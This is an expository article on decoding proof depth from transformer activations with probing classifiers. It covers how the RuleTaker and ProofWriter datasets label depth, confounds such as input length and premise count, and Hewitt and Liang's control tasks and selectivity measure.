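# Control tasks and confounds when decoding proof depth from transformer activations

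## Proof depth, hidden states and what a probe can show

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal numbers contain. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, turns a text into vectors of numbers and revises them layer by layer before it produces an answer. To probe it, a researcher runs many texts through the network, saves some of the vectors, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict a property of each text from them. Early work looked for grammatical properties such as part of speech or tense. Some later studies look for proof depth, the number of deduction steps between a set of premises and a conclusion, and take good predictions as a sign that the network carried out the deduction. A high score alone can't establish that, because deep problems usually differ from shallow ones in simpler ways too, such as being longer.

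### A small theory and its proofs

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers to judge whether a sentence follows from a short list of facts and rules in simple English. Their datasets go by the name RuleTaker. One of their examples has ten facts about four people, among them "Bob is big" and "Bob is round", and four rules:

- Anyone big is rough.
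- Anyone both young and round is kind.
- Anyone both big and round is blue.
- Anyone rough is green.

The facts and rules together are called the theory, and the statement the model must judge true or false is called the query. Any statement the theory doesn't support counts as false.

The theory doesn't state the query "Bob is green", but Bob is big, so he is rough by the first rule and therefore green by the last. This proof applies two rules, so the query has depth 2. "Bob is blue" has depth 1 because its proof applies only one rule, whose two conditions are both facts. "Bob is big" has depth 0 because the theory states it directly.

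When a proof branches, the longest branch sets the depth. Suppose the theory also had a rule that green and round people are friendly. "Bob is friendly" would then have depth 3, because showing that Bob is green takes two rule applications, showing that he is round takes none, and the new rule adds one more. When a statement has several proofs, RuleTaker uses the shallowest. "Charlie is green" has depth 0 because the theory states it, even though it also follows in two steps from the fact that Charlie is big.

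Eleven of the fourteen sentences are distractors, which play no part in the proof that Bob is green. A solver can find the proof mechanically by forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions hold, round after round, until nothing new follows. Here the first round adds that Bob is rough and blue, that Charlie is rough and that Alan is green. The second adds that Bob is green, and the third adds nothing. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, define the depth of a provable query as the round in which it first appears. Depth is therefore a fixed function of the text. This is a problem for probing, because any program that has the theory and the query can compute it.

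### From text to hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a starting vector. Every layer then updates every vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

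Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. For each token, the attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, computes weights over the tokens it has access to and adds a weighted mix of information from them. The second part, $\mathrm{MLP}$, is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer.

In the query "Bob is green", the starting vector for "green" contains no information about Bob's size. Attention can add that information from the fact "Bob is big", along with information from the rules, and later layers can build on the result. One layer might derive that Bob is rough and a later layer that he is green, but whether trained models work this way is an empirical question. The formula also shows that layers add to the vectors instead of replacing them, so much of the information about the original text can remain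 in later layers, alongside anything the model has derived.

### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, distinguishes the original model, the probing dataset and the probe. To probe for proof depth, the researcher runs the model on each theory and query and saves a hidden state from a chosen layer, such as the state of the last token or an average over the tokens of one sentence. The researcher then pairs that state with the known depth. Some studies label only the query, while others label every statement in a proof. The original model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe is trained. The researcher then scores the probe on examples that were not used to train it.

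Most depth probes are linear. A linear classifier treats each depth as a separate category:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per depth. Each row yields a score, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the depth with the highest probability. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make $-\log p_d$ small, where $p_d$ is the probability the probe assigns to the true depth $d$. With depths 0 to 5 and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, the probe has 6,150 adjustable values.

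A scalar regression probe outputs a single number:

$$\hat{d} = w^\top h + b$$

The regression probe is trained to minimise the squared error $(\hat{d} - d)^2$, which fits a single direction $w$ in the space of hidden states along which depth increases. It treats depth as a number, so 4 already lies between 3 and 5, while a classifier would have to learn that order. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, tried both kinds of probe, omitting the intercept $b$ from the regression, and found that the classifier was worse at identifying the final conclusion of a proof.

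### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and it means little unless we know how common each depth is. RuleTaker's deepest test set has 20,192 questions, of which 6,299 have depth 0. A probe that always answers "0" therefore scores 31%, while picking one of the six depths at random scores about 17%.

F1 is computed separately for each depth. For depth 3, precision is the share of the probe's "depth 3" answers that are correct, recall is the share of true depth-3 cases that the probe identifies, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Averaging F1 over all six depths with equal weight gives a low score to a probe that always gives the same answer. The always-0 probe scores 0.48 on depth 0 and 0 on the other five, for an average of 0.08.

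AUROC applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a query is deeper than 2. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for a different target, whether a model's answer will be correct. A probe on simple statistics of the first 48 generated tokens reached 0.515, and adding hidden states raised this by 0.243. The gain from hidden states was only 0.118 over a plain word-frequency classifier on the visible text, which reached 0.641.

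Spearman rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Only the order of the values matters, so predictions of 10, 20 and 30 for true depths of 0, 1 and 2 score 1. This makes it a lenient measure for depth, because anything that rises consistently with depth, including the length of the text, also scores 1.

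### Computable, computed, used

A good score on any of these measures could support three quite different claims.

The weakest claim is that depth can be computed from the hidden states. To support it, a probe only needs to beat guessing on new examples. The claim is close to trivial if the probe is powerful, because depth is a function of the text and the hidden states preserve much of the text. *Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the earlier literature as showing that an expressive enough probe recovers any property the input determines. In the extreme case, the probe does the forward chaining and the transformer supplies only the sentences.

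A stronger claim is that the model has computed the depth, or at least something equivalent to it, by working through the deduction. This claim needs evidence against two other explanations. The first is that the probe, rather than the model, computed the depth. This is less likely with a linear probe, and control tasks with random labels try to measure it. The second is that the probe picked up a surface quantity, a property such as token count that requires no deduction. A surface quantity is a confound when it correlates with depth well enough for a probe to score well without reading depth. Using a linear probe does not rule this out, since surface quantities are often the easiest to decode linearly.

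A model could also perform deduction without encoding proof depth. A model that chains forward has to keep track of what follows from the theory, but it doesn't obviously have to count the rounds. It could derive that Bob is green without encoding the proof's depth of 2 anywhere in its activations. A failed depth probe is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning. It shows only that this kind of probe could not decode depth at that layer and token.

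The third claim is that the model uses depth to reach its answer. No probe score can show this, however high, because the probe is a separate model and nothing forces the transformer to read what the probe reads. The evidence has to come from intervention: change the information inside the network and see whether the answers change. For a regression probe with direction $w$, one simple intervention removes that direction from the hidden state:

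$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

After this edit, the probe outputs the same number for every input. If the transformer's answers get worse, it relied on something along $w$, but that need not be depth. If the probe had learned to track text length, the experiment would show that the model uses text length. If the answers stay the same, the model may still hold the information elsewhere in redundant form, as Barez and colleagues caution.

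Experiments have shown that probes can decode information a model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines the nesting depth of brackets, which is closely related to proof depth. Probes could decode nesting depth even on inputs unlike the training data, yet removing the directions they relied on had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from tokens that no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, swapping tokens between images flipped the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from those tokens. Models may also encode information that is irrelevant to their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered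 a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task.

### What goes along with depth

Input length is the most obvious confound, because a longer proof needs more sentences to state its premises. The link is tightest where a dataset has no distractors. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built such a benchmark from small logic programs. Its median input grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,071 at depth 22, and length and depth correlate at 0.97. Their "probing" means testing the models' answers, not reading hidden states. A regression they fitted to the accuracy of four models on this benchmark attributed nearly all of the decline to length and almost none to depth, but they did not trust the split. When two quantities are so strongly correlated, small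 estimation errors determine how much of the effect is attributed to each. A probe trained on data like this would have the same problem.

Premise count rises with depth because every extra step needs a rule, and each condition of that rule may need its own proof. In the same benchmark, the median number of rules is 3 at depth 2 and 95 at depth 10. Premise count also correlates with truth, because adding a rule to a theory without negation can make more statements provable but never fewer. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) uses this argument to show that rule count will predict the answer in almost any logic dataset that nobody has deliberately balanced. In one such dataset, Vompa and Tammet measured a correlation with provability of 0.28 for rule count and 0.43 for the number of times the query's symbol occurs. These correlations are with truth rather than depth, but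 most RuleTaker queries deeper than 2 are true, so a feature that predicts one there partly predicts the other.

A query that follows its theory appears later when the theory is longer, so query position also reflects theory length. When a text lists the steps of a proof in order, position tracks depth more directly, because later steps are deeper. Hidden states hold this kind of information. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover how far along a model is in its written reasoning, though less well on long traces.

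Sentence form matters most when a study labels every statement in a proof. In RuleTaker-style theories, a sentence that begins with "If someone is" must be a given rule rather than a derived conclusion, so its grammar alone shows that it is a premise.

A true query of depth 0 typically copies a fact from the theory word for word, and transformers learn to detect such copies very easily. Clark and colleagues trained one model on depth-0 questions only. It answered all of those correctly but only 10.2% of the questions at depth 4, far below chance, because it had learned to call everything false unless the theory stated it. A probe that could only tell depth 0 from greater depths, and answered "1" for all the greater depths, would still score 53% on RuleTaker's deepest test set.

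For each study that reads proof depth from a transformer's activations, we therefore need to know how much of the score remains after accounting for length, premise count, position, form and repetition, and whether the model's own deduction best explains the remainder.

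## How RuleTaker and ProofWriter label depth when a query has several proofs or none

To interpret a probe's score, we need to know what its labels count. Several depth-probing studies take their labels from ProofWriter, a revised and extended version of RuleTaker. In both datasets, some queries have one proof, some have many and some have none, and "depth 2" means something different in each case.

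### Generating theories and questions

Clark and colleagues wrote a program that generates small theories at random, each with 1 to 16 facts and up to nine rules. Each rule has one or two conditions. Half of the examples describe people by their attributes, and the other half describe animals that also chase, eat or like one another. The program chains forward to find everything that follows from a theory and records all the proofs. To get deep questions, it keeps generating theories and discards those whose conclusions are too shallow.

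The five resulting datasets have about 100,000 questions each, with maximum question depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. For every theory in the depth-5 dataset, the program turns one conclusion at each depth from 0 to 5 into a true question and negates a conclusion at each depth to make a false one. It then adds at most twelve questions about statements that don't follow from the theory, for a maximum of 24 questions per theory.

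This design is useful for probing because each theory in the depth-5 dataset supplies provable questions at all six depths, so theory length and rule count can't separate the deep questions from the shallow ones. Pooling the five datasets removes this control, because theories that pass the depth-5 test have more derivable conclusions than the rest. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reports an average of 9.8 per theory in the depth-5 dataset, against 1.0 in the depth-0 dataset.

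ProofWriter keeps this structure and corrects some faults. A bug in RuleTaker had allowed a few theories in which a fact depends on itself through a negated condition, as in "if Bob is not kind then Bob is kind". Such a theory may have several valid assignments of true and false, or none, so depth has no clear meaning in it. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the theories that contain negation. They also made an open-world version, in which a statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes is labeled unknown instead of false.

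The depth in a dataset's name limits the depth of its questions, but not the depth of the conclusions that its theories imply. Theories in ProofWriter's depth-5 dataset have conclusions as deep as 10, and at least one theory in the closed-world depth-0 dataset has a conclusion at depth 8. A model that chains forward through that theory would do eight rounds of deduction before answering a question that it could have answered by checking the stated facts.

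### Five steps to "Fiona is nice"

Zhong and colleagues print a ProofWriter theory with 14 facts and nine rules about Dave, Erin, Fiona and Gary. It states only two things about Fiona, that she is cold and that she is kind. Five of the rules matter for the query "Fiona is nice":

- Anyone cold is green.
- Anyone green is young.
- Anyone both green and young is smart.
- Anyone smart is red.
- Anyone both green and red is nice.

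Forward chaining derives that Fiona is green in the first round, young in the second, smart in the third, red in the fourth and nice in the fifth. A sixth round adds nothing. The query therefore has depth 5, and no shorter proof exists, because Fiona must be red to be nice and smart to be red.

The same conclusion has a shorter proof for each of the other three people. "Erin is nice" has depth 1, because the theory already states that Erin is green and red. "Dave is nice" has depth 2, because Dave is green and smart but must first become red. "Gary is nice" has depth 3, because a sixth rule makes kind, smart people cold, so Gary becomes cold, then green, then nice. The four queries share a theory and differ only in the name, but their depths are 1, 2, 3 and 5. Comparing queries within one theory therefore varies depth while keeping the theory's length, the number of rules and the form of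 the query fixed.

Adding the fact "Fiona is red" reduces the query's depth from 5 to 2. Fiona still becomes green in the first round, but she now becomes nice in the second, because both conditions of the last rule hold by then. The five-step proof is still valid because every sentence it uses is still in the theory. A model could still derive "red" from "smart" and never use the new fact.

RuleTaker would label this query 2, the depth of its shallowest proof. The Allen Institute for AI's later Python release of the generator, *ruletaker*, names the field `min_proof_depth`. In its sample output, the field is 2 for a proof that a lion is nice because it is cold, and cold because it likes a cow. Anyone who generates new data with this code should check that field because, according to the documentation, the initial release returns no depth for statements it proves.

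ProofWriter stores every proof, and some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000, but each question has a single depth label. One theory in a Hugging Face copy of the dataset includes the facts that Charlie is blue, green, round and rough. Its rules lead from blue to green, from green to round and from round to rough, so "Charlie is rough" has proofs of zero, one, two and three steps. The depth field is 0, while the proof field starts with the bare fact and lists longer derivations after the word "OR".

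### Depth, rule applications and premises

Depth is one of several measures of a proof's size, and a proof that is smaller by one measure can be larger by another. The original proof that Fiona is nice has depth 5 and applies five rules to one fact, "Fiona is cold". With "Fiona is red" added, the shallowest proof has depth 2 and applies two rules, but it needs two facts. A probe that tracked the number of facts would rank the depth-2 proof as deeper than the depth-5 proof.

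Even the number of rule applications depends on how we draw the proof. The original proof uses "Fiona is green" three times, to show that Fiona is young, smart and nice. It has five rule applications if we draw it as a graph, where later steps can reuse a conclusion, and seven if we draw it as a tree, where we derive "green" again for each use. The depth is 5 either way.

The shallowest proof of a query can use more rules than a deeper one. A single chain of four rules has depth 4, while a proof of depth 3 can need seven rule applications if the last rule has two conditions, each proved by a two-condition rule whose own conditions each take one more rule. Tafjord and colleagues trained their proof-writing model on one of each query's shortest proofs, chosen at random. The depth of that proof matches the RuleTaker label if "shortest" means least depth, but may not if it means fewest rule applications.

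The choice of proof also determines which sentences are distractors. In the enlarged theory, the rule that makes green people young is a distractor for the two-step proof but essential to the five-step one. Clark and colleagues faced this problem when they deleted sentences to see which ones a model's answers depended on. They counted a sentence as critical only if every proof uses it. By that standard, "Fiona is red" isn't critical because the query stays true without it, but deleting it would change the depth from 2 to 5.

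Studies that label every statement in a proof need a depth for each one as well. Zhong and colleagues treat the proof as a graph with an arrow from each condition to the conclusion it supports. For a statement $v$, let $L(v)$ be the length of the longest path from $v$ to the final conclusion. Their node depth is

$$\mathrm{depth}(v) = \max_u L(u) - L(v),$$

where $u$ ranges over all statements in the proof. For the original Fiona proof, the possible measures are:

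| Statement about Fiona | Round of forward chaining | Longest path to "nice" | Shortest path to "nice" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| cold | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| green | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| young | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| smart | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| red | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| nice | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"Fiona is green" is four steps from the conclusion by the longest path, which goes through young, smart and red. By the shortest path it is one step away, because the last rule uses it directly. But that rule also requires Fiona to be red, so no one could reach the conclusion by the short path alone. Using the shortest path would also place "green" closer to the conclusion than "young", even though "young" follows from "green". Zhong and colleagues chose the longest path for reasons like these.

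Node depth equals the round of forward chaining for every statement in this proof, but not in general. In the two-step proof from the enlarged theory, "Fiona is red" is a stated fact, so it has depth 0 as a query. But its node depth is 1, because it lies one step from the conclusion while "Fiona is cold" lies two steps away. Node depth counts back from the end of the proof, so a premise that is used late gets a high value even though it didn't have to be derived.

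### Queries without a proof

When a query doesn't follow from the theory, it has no proof, so RuleTaker bases the depth label on failed attempts to prove it. Each rule that could establish the query starts one attempt, which works backwards from the query. The attempt fails along one or more branches, and RuleTaker takes the depth of the shallowest failed branch. If there are several attempts, the label is the largest of these depths.

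In the earlier theory about Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave, Dave is only green and rough. Suppose we add a rule that blue people are kind and ask whether Dave is kind. We can try to prove it with the rule that young, round people are kind, but this fails after one step because Dave is neither. We can also try the new rule, which requires Dave to be blue. He would have to be big and round to be blue, so this attempt fails after two steps. The extra failed attempt raises the label from 1 to 2, whereas an extra proof of a provable query can only lower the label or leave it unchanged.

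ProofWriter drops this convention. Tafjord and colleagues mark the depth of unprovable questions as "N/A", and they report about 2,000 questions at each depth in the depth-5 test set, plus about 8,000 without a proof. Comparing this with RuleTaker's counts shows roughly where RuleTaker had put the unprovable questions:

| RuleTaker depth label | Questions | Roughly how many have no proof |
|---:|---:|---:|
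| 0 | 6,299 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 900 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 400 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 100 |
| 5 | 2,003 | almost none |

About two thirds of the questions at depth 0 have no proof, while nearly all questions at depth 5 have one. The average depth label is about 0.7 for questions without a proof and 2.5 for the others, so the output of a probe that detected only whether a proof exists would correlate with depth. Questions that a proof shows to be false also count as having a proof, because the generator also asks about conclusions in negated form. Clark and colleagues describe most questions deeper than 2 as true, but they presumably mean the facts behind the questions.

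RuleTaker measures depth backward from the query, and measuring forward from the facts can give a very different number. No rule in the Fiona theory concludes that anyone is kind, so a backward search for "Dave is kind" stops immediately, at depth 0. Forward chaining isn't directed at a particular query, so it derives statements about everyone until round 5, when it derives "Fiona is nice". Only then is it clear that "Dave is kind" was never derived.

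Backward search can also take more steps than forward chaining. Suppose four rules lead from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but the theory contains no facts that would start the chain. A backward search for E goes through all four rules before it fails at A. Forward chaining stops at once because it can't apply any of them.

The shallowest proof of a provable query has the same depth whether it is measured by forward or backward chaining, but the two measures can differ for unprovable queries. Vompa and Tammet point out that earlier work usually measured unprovable queries by backward depth-first search, which follows one line of rules to its end before trying another. When they balanced random theories by that measure, forward depth for the unprovable queries was still heavily skewed towards shallow values. A model could then predict that a query was unprovable because forward chaining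 ended early. They relabelled each unprovable query with the last round in which forward chaining derives anything new. This removes the mismatch but gives every unprovable query about one theory the same depth, so a probe could predict that depth without using the query.

A successful proof can also depend on a failed search. Suppose the rule is that young people are big unless they are kind. In the closed-world version of ProofWriter, the condition "not kind" holds if nothing proves "kind". The proof records this condition as an endpoint, like a stated fact, so it adds no depth. But confirming it may mean ruling out several chains of rules, so a query labelled depth 1 can require much more than one step of deduction.

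### Cleaning the labels

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) had to sort out these labels before probing Meta's language model LLaMA in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. They noticed that the original split groups questions by maximum depth, so a file named for depth 5 contains many shallower questions. Taking the label from the file name therefore gives the wrong depth for most questions. The data allows a better split. Hugging Face's *proofwriter*, another copy of the dataset, stores the maximum depth in `maxD` and each question's own depth in `QDep`, along with counts of facts and rules and a list of all proofs.

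Hou and colleagues re-sorted the questions by the depth of each question's own proof. They then removed problems with more than one annotated proof and problems whose proofs contain loops. Random rules easily produce loops. In the Fiona theory, nice people are green, and green people who are also red are nice, so a search that doesn't check for loops could keep applying the same two rules. Hou and colleagues also removed a few questions whose annotated depth was clearly wrong, such as a depth of 5 for a proof with only four nodes.

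The cleaned test set has 24,270 questions at depth 0, 12,044 at depth 1, 7,215 at depth 2, 4,132 at depth 3, 1,765 at depth 4 and 1,756 at depth 5. Always guessing depth 0 gives 47% accuracy, so 50% accuracy would be unimpressive. The same guess has an average F1 of only 0.11.

Most of this imbalance seems to come from pooling the five datasets. The total of 51,182 questions is far larger than any one dataset's test set, which has about 20,000. All five datasets have questions at depth 0, but only the deepest has any at depths 4 and 5. Taking two questions per depth from each theory in all five test sets would give about 24,000 at depth 0 and just under 2,000 at depth 5, which is close to the actual counts. If the numbers do come from pooling, many of the shallow questions in the cleaned data come from theories that support only shallow proofs, and a probe can learn to recognise those theories.

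Hou and colleagues kept only depths 0 and 1 for their main experiments, about 70% of the cleaned questions. Always guessing depth 0 would give 67% accuracy on the remaining test questions.

### The order of the steps

They discarded the deeper questions because even a single annotated proof doesn't determine the order of reasoning. In their example, Erin is cold, cold people are rough and rough people are white. The annotated proof first derives that Erin is rough, then that Erin is white. But someone could instead combine the two rules into one, that cold people are white, and then apply it to Erin. Both routes use the same three sentences and reach the same answer.

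The second route never produces the statement "Erin is rough". A probe for this intermediate conclusion could therefore fail on a model that reasoned soundly by that route. Removing problems with several annotated proofs would not remove this one, because the dataset lists only one proof for it. ProofWriter's proofs apply rules to facts and to conclusions about particular people or animals, so they leave out any step that joins one rule to another.

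With longer chains, the order in which a solver combines the fact and rules also changes how many steps must happen one after another. If a fact is followed by eight rules in a row, forward chaining needs eight rounds. A solver that merges neighbouring rules in parallel needs four, because it can reduce the eight rules to four, then two, then one, and apply that one to the fact in the fourth round. This matters for transformers because each layer can process many tokens at once, but the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another. A query labelled 8 is eight steps deep for forward chaining, but nobody knows in advance whether a trained model does forward chaining.

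### Choosing a label

Every labelling choice leaves some of these problems unsolved, and each can bias a probe differently. Dropping queries with several proofs makes the depth label unambiguous but changes the sample. Extra proofs are more likely when many facts and rules can combine, so the remaining queries will tend to come from sparser theories. This effect may differ by depth, which could create a new correlation between depth and theory size. Dropping these queries also discards cases such as the enlarged Fiona theory, where whether a probe predicts 2 or 5 would be most informative.

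Dropping queries without a proof removes the need for a rule that assigns them a depth, and also removes the correlation between depth and provability. But the probe then can't be used to study how a model handles a failed search for a proof.

Labeling every provable query with the depth of its shallowest proof retains more of the data. This label fits forward chaining well, but if the model used a longer proof, a probe that correctly reads that proof's depth will be scored as wrong. The label also confounds depth 0 with word-for-word repetition of a fact in the context.

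Another option is to accept any depth for which a proof exists. For "Fiona is nice" in the enlarged theory, both 2 and 5 would then count as correct. This avoids marking a probe wrong for predicting the depth of a legitimate alternative proof, but it makes guessing easier. For "Charlie is rough", which has proofs of depth 0, 1, 2 and 3, a random guess between 0 and 5 is right two thirds of the time. Queries with many proofs would look the easiest to decode, so a control probe has to be scored against the same sets of accepted answers.

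A researcher can also train the same probe on rival labels, such as shallowest depth, deepest proof and number of rule applications, and see which one it predicts best. The comparison depends on queries where the labels disagree, and those may be few and unusual. The original Fiona query doesn't help, because all three labels are 5 if we draw the proof as a graph. The probe may also predict a rival label better only because that label follows surface quantities such as rule count. For instance, adding a rule to a theory without negation can't reduce the depth of the deepest proof, so that depth is likely to follow rule count more closely than the shallowest depth does. Each rival label therefore needs its own baseline from surface quantities, and researchers can compare labels by how far the hidden states improve on those baselines.

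## Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and the measure of selectivity

A baseline built from surface quantities measures how well a program could predict depth without the hidden states. But a probe can also score well by memorising its training examples, and detecting this requires a different baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised one for probes that predict grammatical properties of words. They trained each probe twice on the same hidden states, once on the real labels and once on randomly assigned labels. If a probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence that the hidden states encode grammar.

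### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text annotated by hand with 45 tags such as "singular noun" and "past-tense verb". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, or word type, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If they drew the preposition tag for "love", the word would be tagged as a preposition in both "love is blind" and "they love music", although it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second.

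This design combines structure and randomness. It has structure because the label is a fixed function of the word type, so a probe that has learned the label of "love" can apply it in a new sentence. It has randomness because chance picked the function, so grammar gives no clue to the label. The measure they built on it is a simple difference:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

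The best possible control score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

They also built a control for dependency edge prediction, where the probe must find the word that a given word depends on grammatically, as "Bob" depends on "likes" in "Bob likes the cow". The possible answers vary with the length of the sentence, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: the answer is always the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

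### How much the probes memorised

The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. On its first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units here, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The MLP has over a million parameters, while the linear probe has about 46,000. The extra capacity raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so the MLP's slightly better tagging is poor evidence that the hidden states encode grammar the linear probe missed.

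Hewitt and Liang then tried to limit memorisation without losing accuracy on the real task. For tagging, the most effective way was to force the probe through a bottleneck of only ten dimensions. Dropout, a popular method that randomly zeroes some values during training, helped the linear probe but not the MLP:

| Tagging probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
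| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, ten dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, ten hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked on both tasks when set to the right strength. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging, though it helped the MLPs on edges.

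Selectivity was much lower on dependency edges. The default MLP scored 92.3% on the real edges and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. Weight decay raised selectivity to 6.2 and reduced accuracy on the real edges to 90.5%. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 by default and 16.7 with dropout. The MLPs were still the most accurate edge probes after tuning for selectivity, so some information about sentence structure may be in a form that simple probes can't decode. Researchers disagree about whether that justifies using a more complex probe.

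### Which layer is better?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, scoring 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2. But its accuracy on the control task fell much further, from 71.2% to 65.2%, so selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4) than on layer 1 (26.0). They suggested that words are easier to identify from layer 1. Since most words usually take the same tag, a probe on layer 1 could do well by recognising words and recalling their tags.

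The reversal also occurred for MLPs on both tasks. Hewitt and Liang describe it as consistent across all their probes, but in their results the bilinear edge probe is an exception, with a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

Two later studies put layer 1 back in front. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measured what a layer adds to the plain word vector. They trained one probe on the word vector $B$ joined to the hidden state $h$, and another on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, then compared their performance:

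$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Both probes have access to the word, so a layer's score doesn't depend on whether it preserves the word's identity. On coarse part-of-speech tags, layer 1 added 0.22 bits of usable information and layer 2 added 0.20. The more common method, which subtracts the score of a probe on $B$ alone, had given 0.20 and 0.16. Word identity therefore explained part of layer 1's lead but not all of it.

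Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, counted the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This count, the description length, includes the bits needed to communicate or learn the probe. The real tags took 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2, while the random tags took 515 and 717. Accuracy was less stable, since layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one random seed and lower with another. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, although the random tags took far more bits to send.

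Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that word identity distorts comparisons between layers, but selectivity over-corrected for it. It lowers a layer's score for representing word identity well, even if the layer also represents grammar well.

### High selectivity with a confound

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words from a given set of hidden states. It doesn't test whether the probe uses the intended property or something correlated with it.

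A probe that predicts depth well using only token count will do badly on random labels, which have nothing to do with token count, so its selectivity will be high. A stronger correlation between length and depth would raise selectivity further. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to show that hidden states genuinely encode the target property.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, provides a real example of this problem. Its probe separated two groups of tasks with 99.75% accuracy, while a probe trained on random labels reached only 48.75%. Yet a classifier that used only word frequencies also did well, because the two groups differed in vocabulary and subject matter. The paper therefore claims only to have separated the groups it studied, not to have found a general direction for reasoning.

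Controls are better at catching probes that exploit the label set. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether nonlinear probes could decode an object's colour from vectors from six language models. The right colour was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. But the task had only about eight colours, so a probe could list them all without any information about the object. Control probes did at least as well in all six models, and the paper rejected the results.

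The original design also suits proof depth poorly. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. "Fiona is nice" and "Dave is nice" have depths 5 and 2 in the ProofWriter theory above, but both end in "nice". A word-based control would give that token the same random label in both sentences, and so would test whether a probe can memorise adjectives. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unnecessary for its probes of character counting, because token identity alone gives no basis for the answer. The same argument applies to depth, but it rules out only token identity as a shortcut, so a useful control for depth has to tie its random labels to another feature, such as premise count.

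### Random labels and encoded words

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed in *Probing via Prompting* that the model also contributes to learning a control task, whereas Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn one. They compared linear and MLP probes with a method that has no separate classifier. The method trains a short prefix of artificial vectors, places it before the input and has a frozen GPT-2 output the tag.

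Prompting scored 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on the control task's random ones, for a selectivity of 19.8. The MLP's selectivity was 24.4 and the linear probe's was 40.8, so prompting looked the most prone to memorising. Li and colleagues then replaced GPT-2's weights with random values. Accuracy on the control task fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. The control scores would have stayed about the same if the probe alone had been responsible for them.

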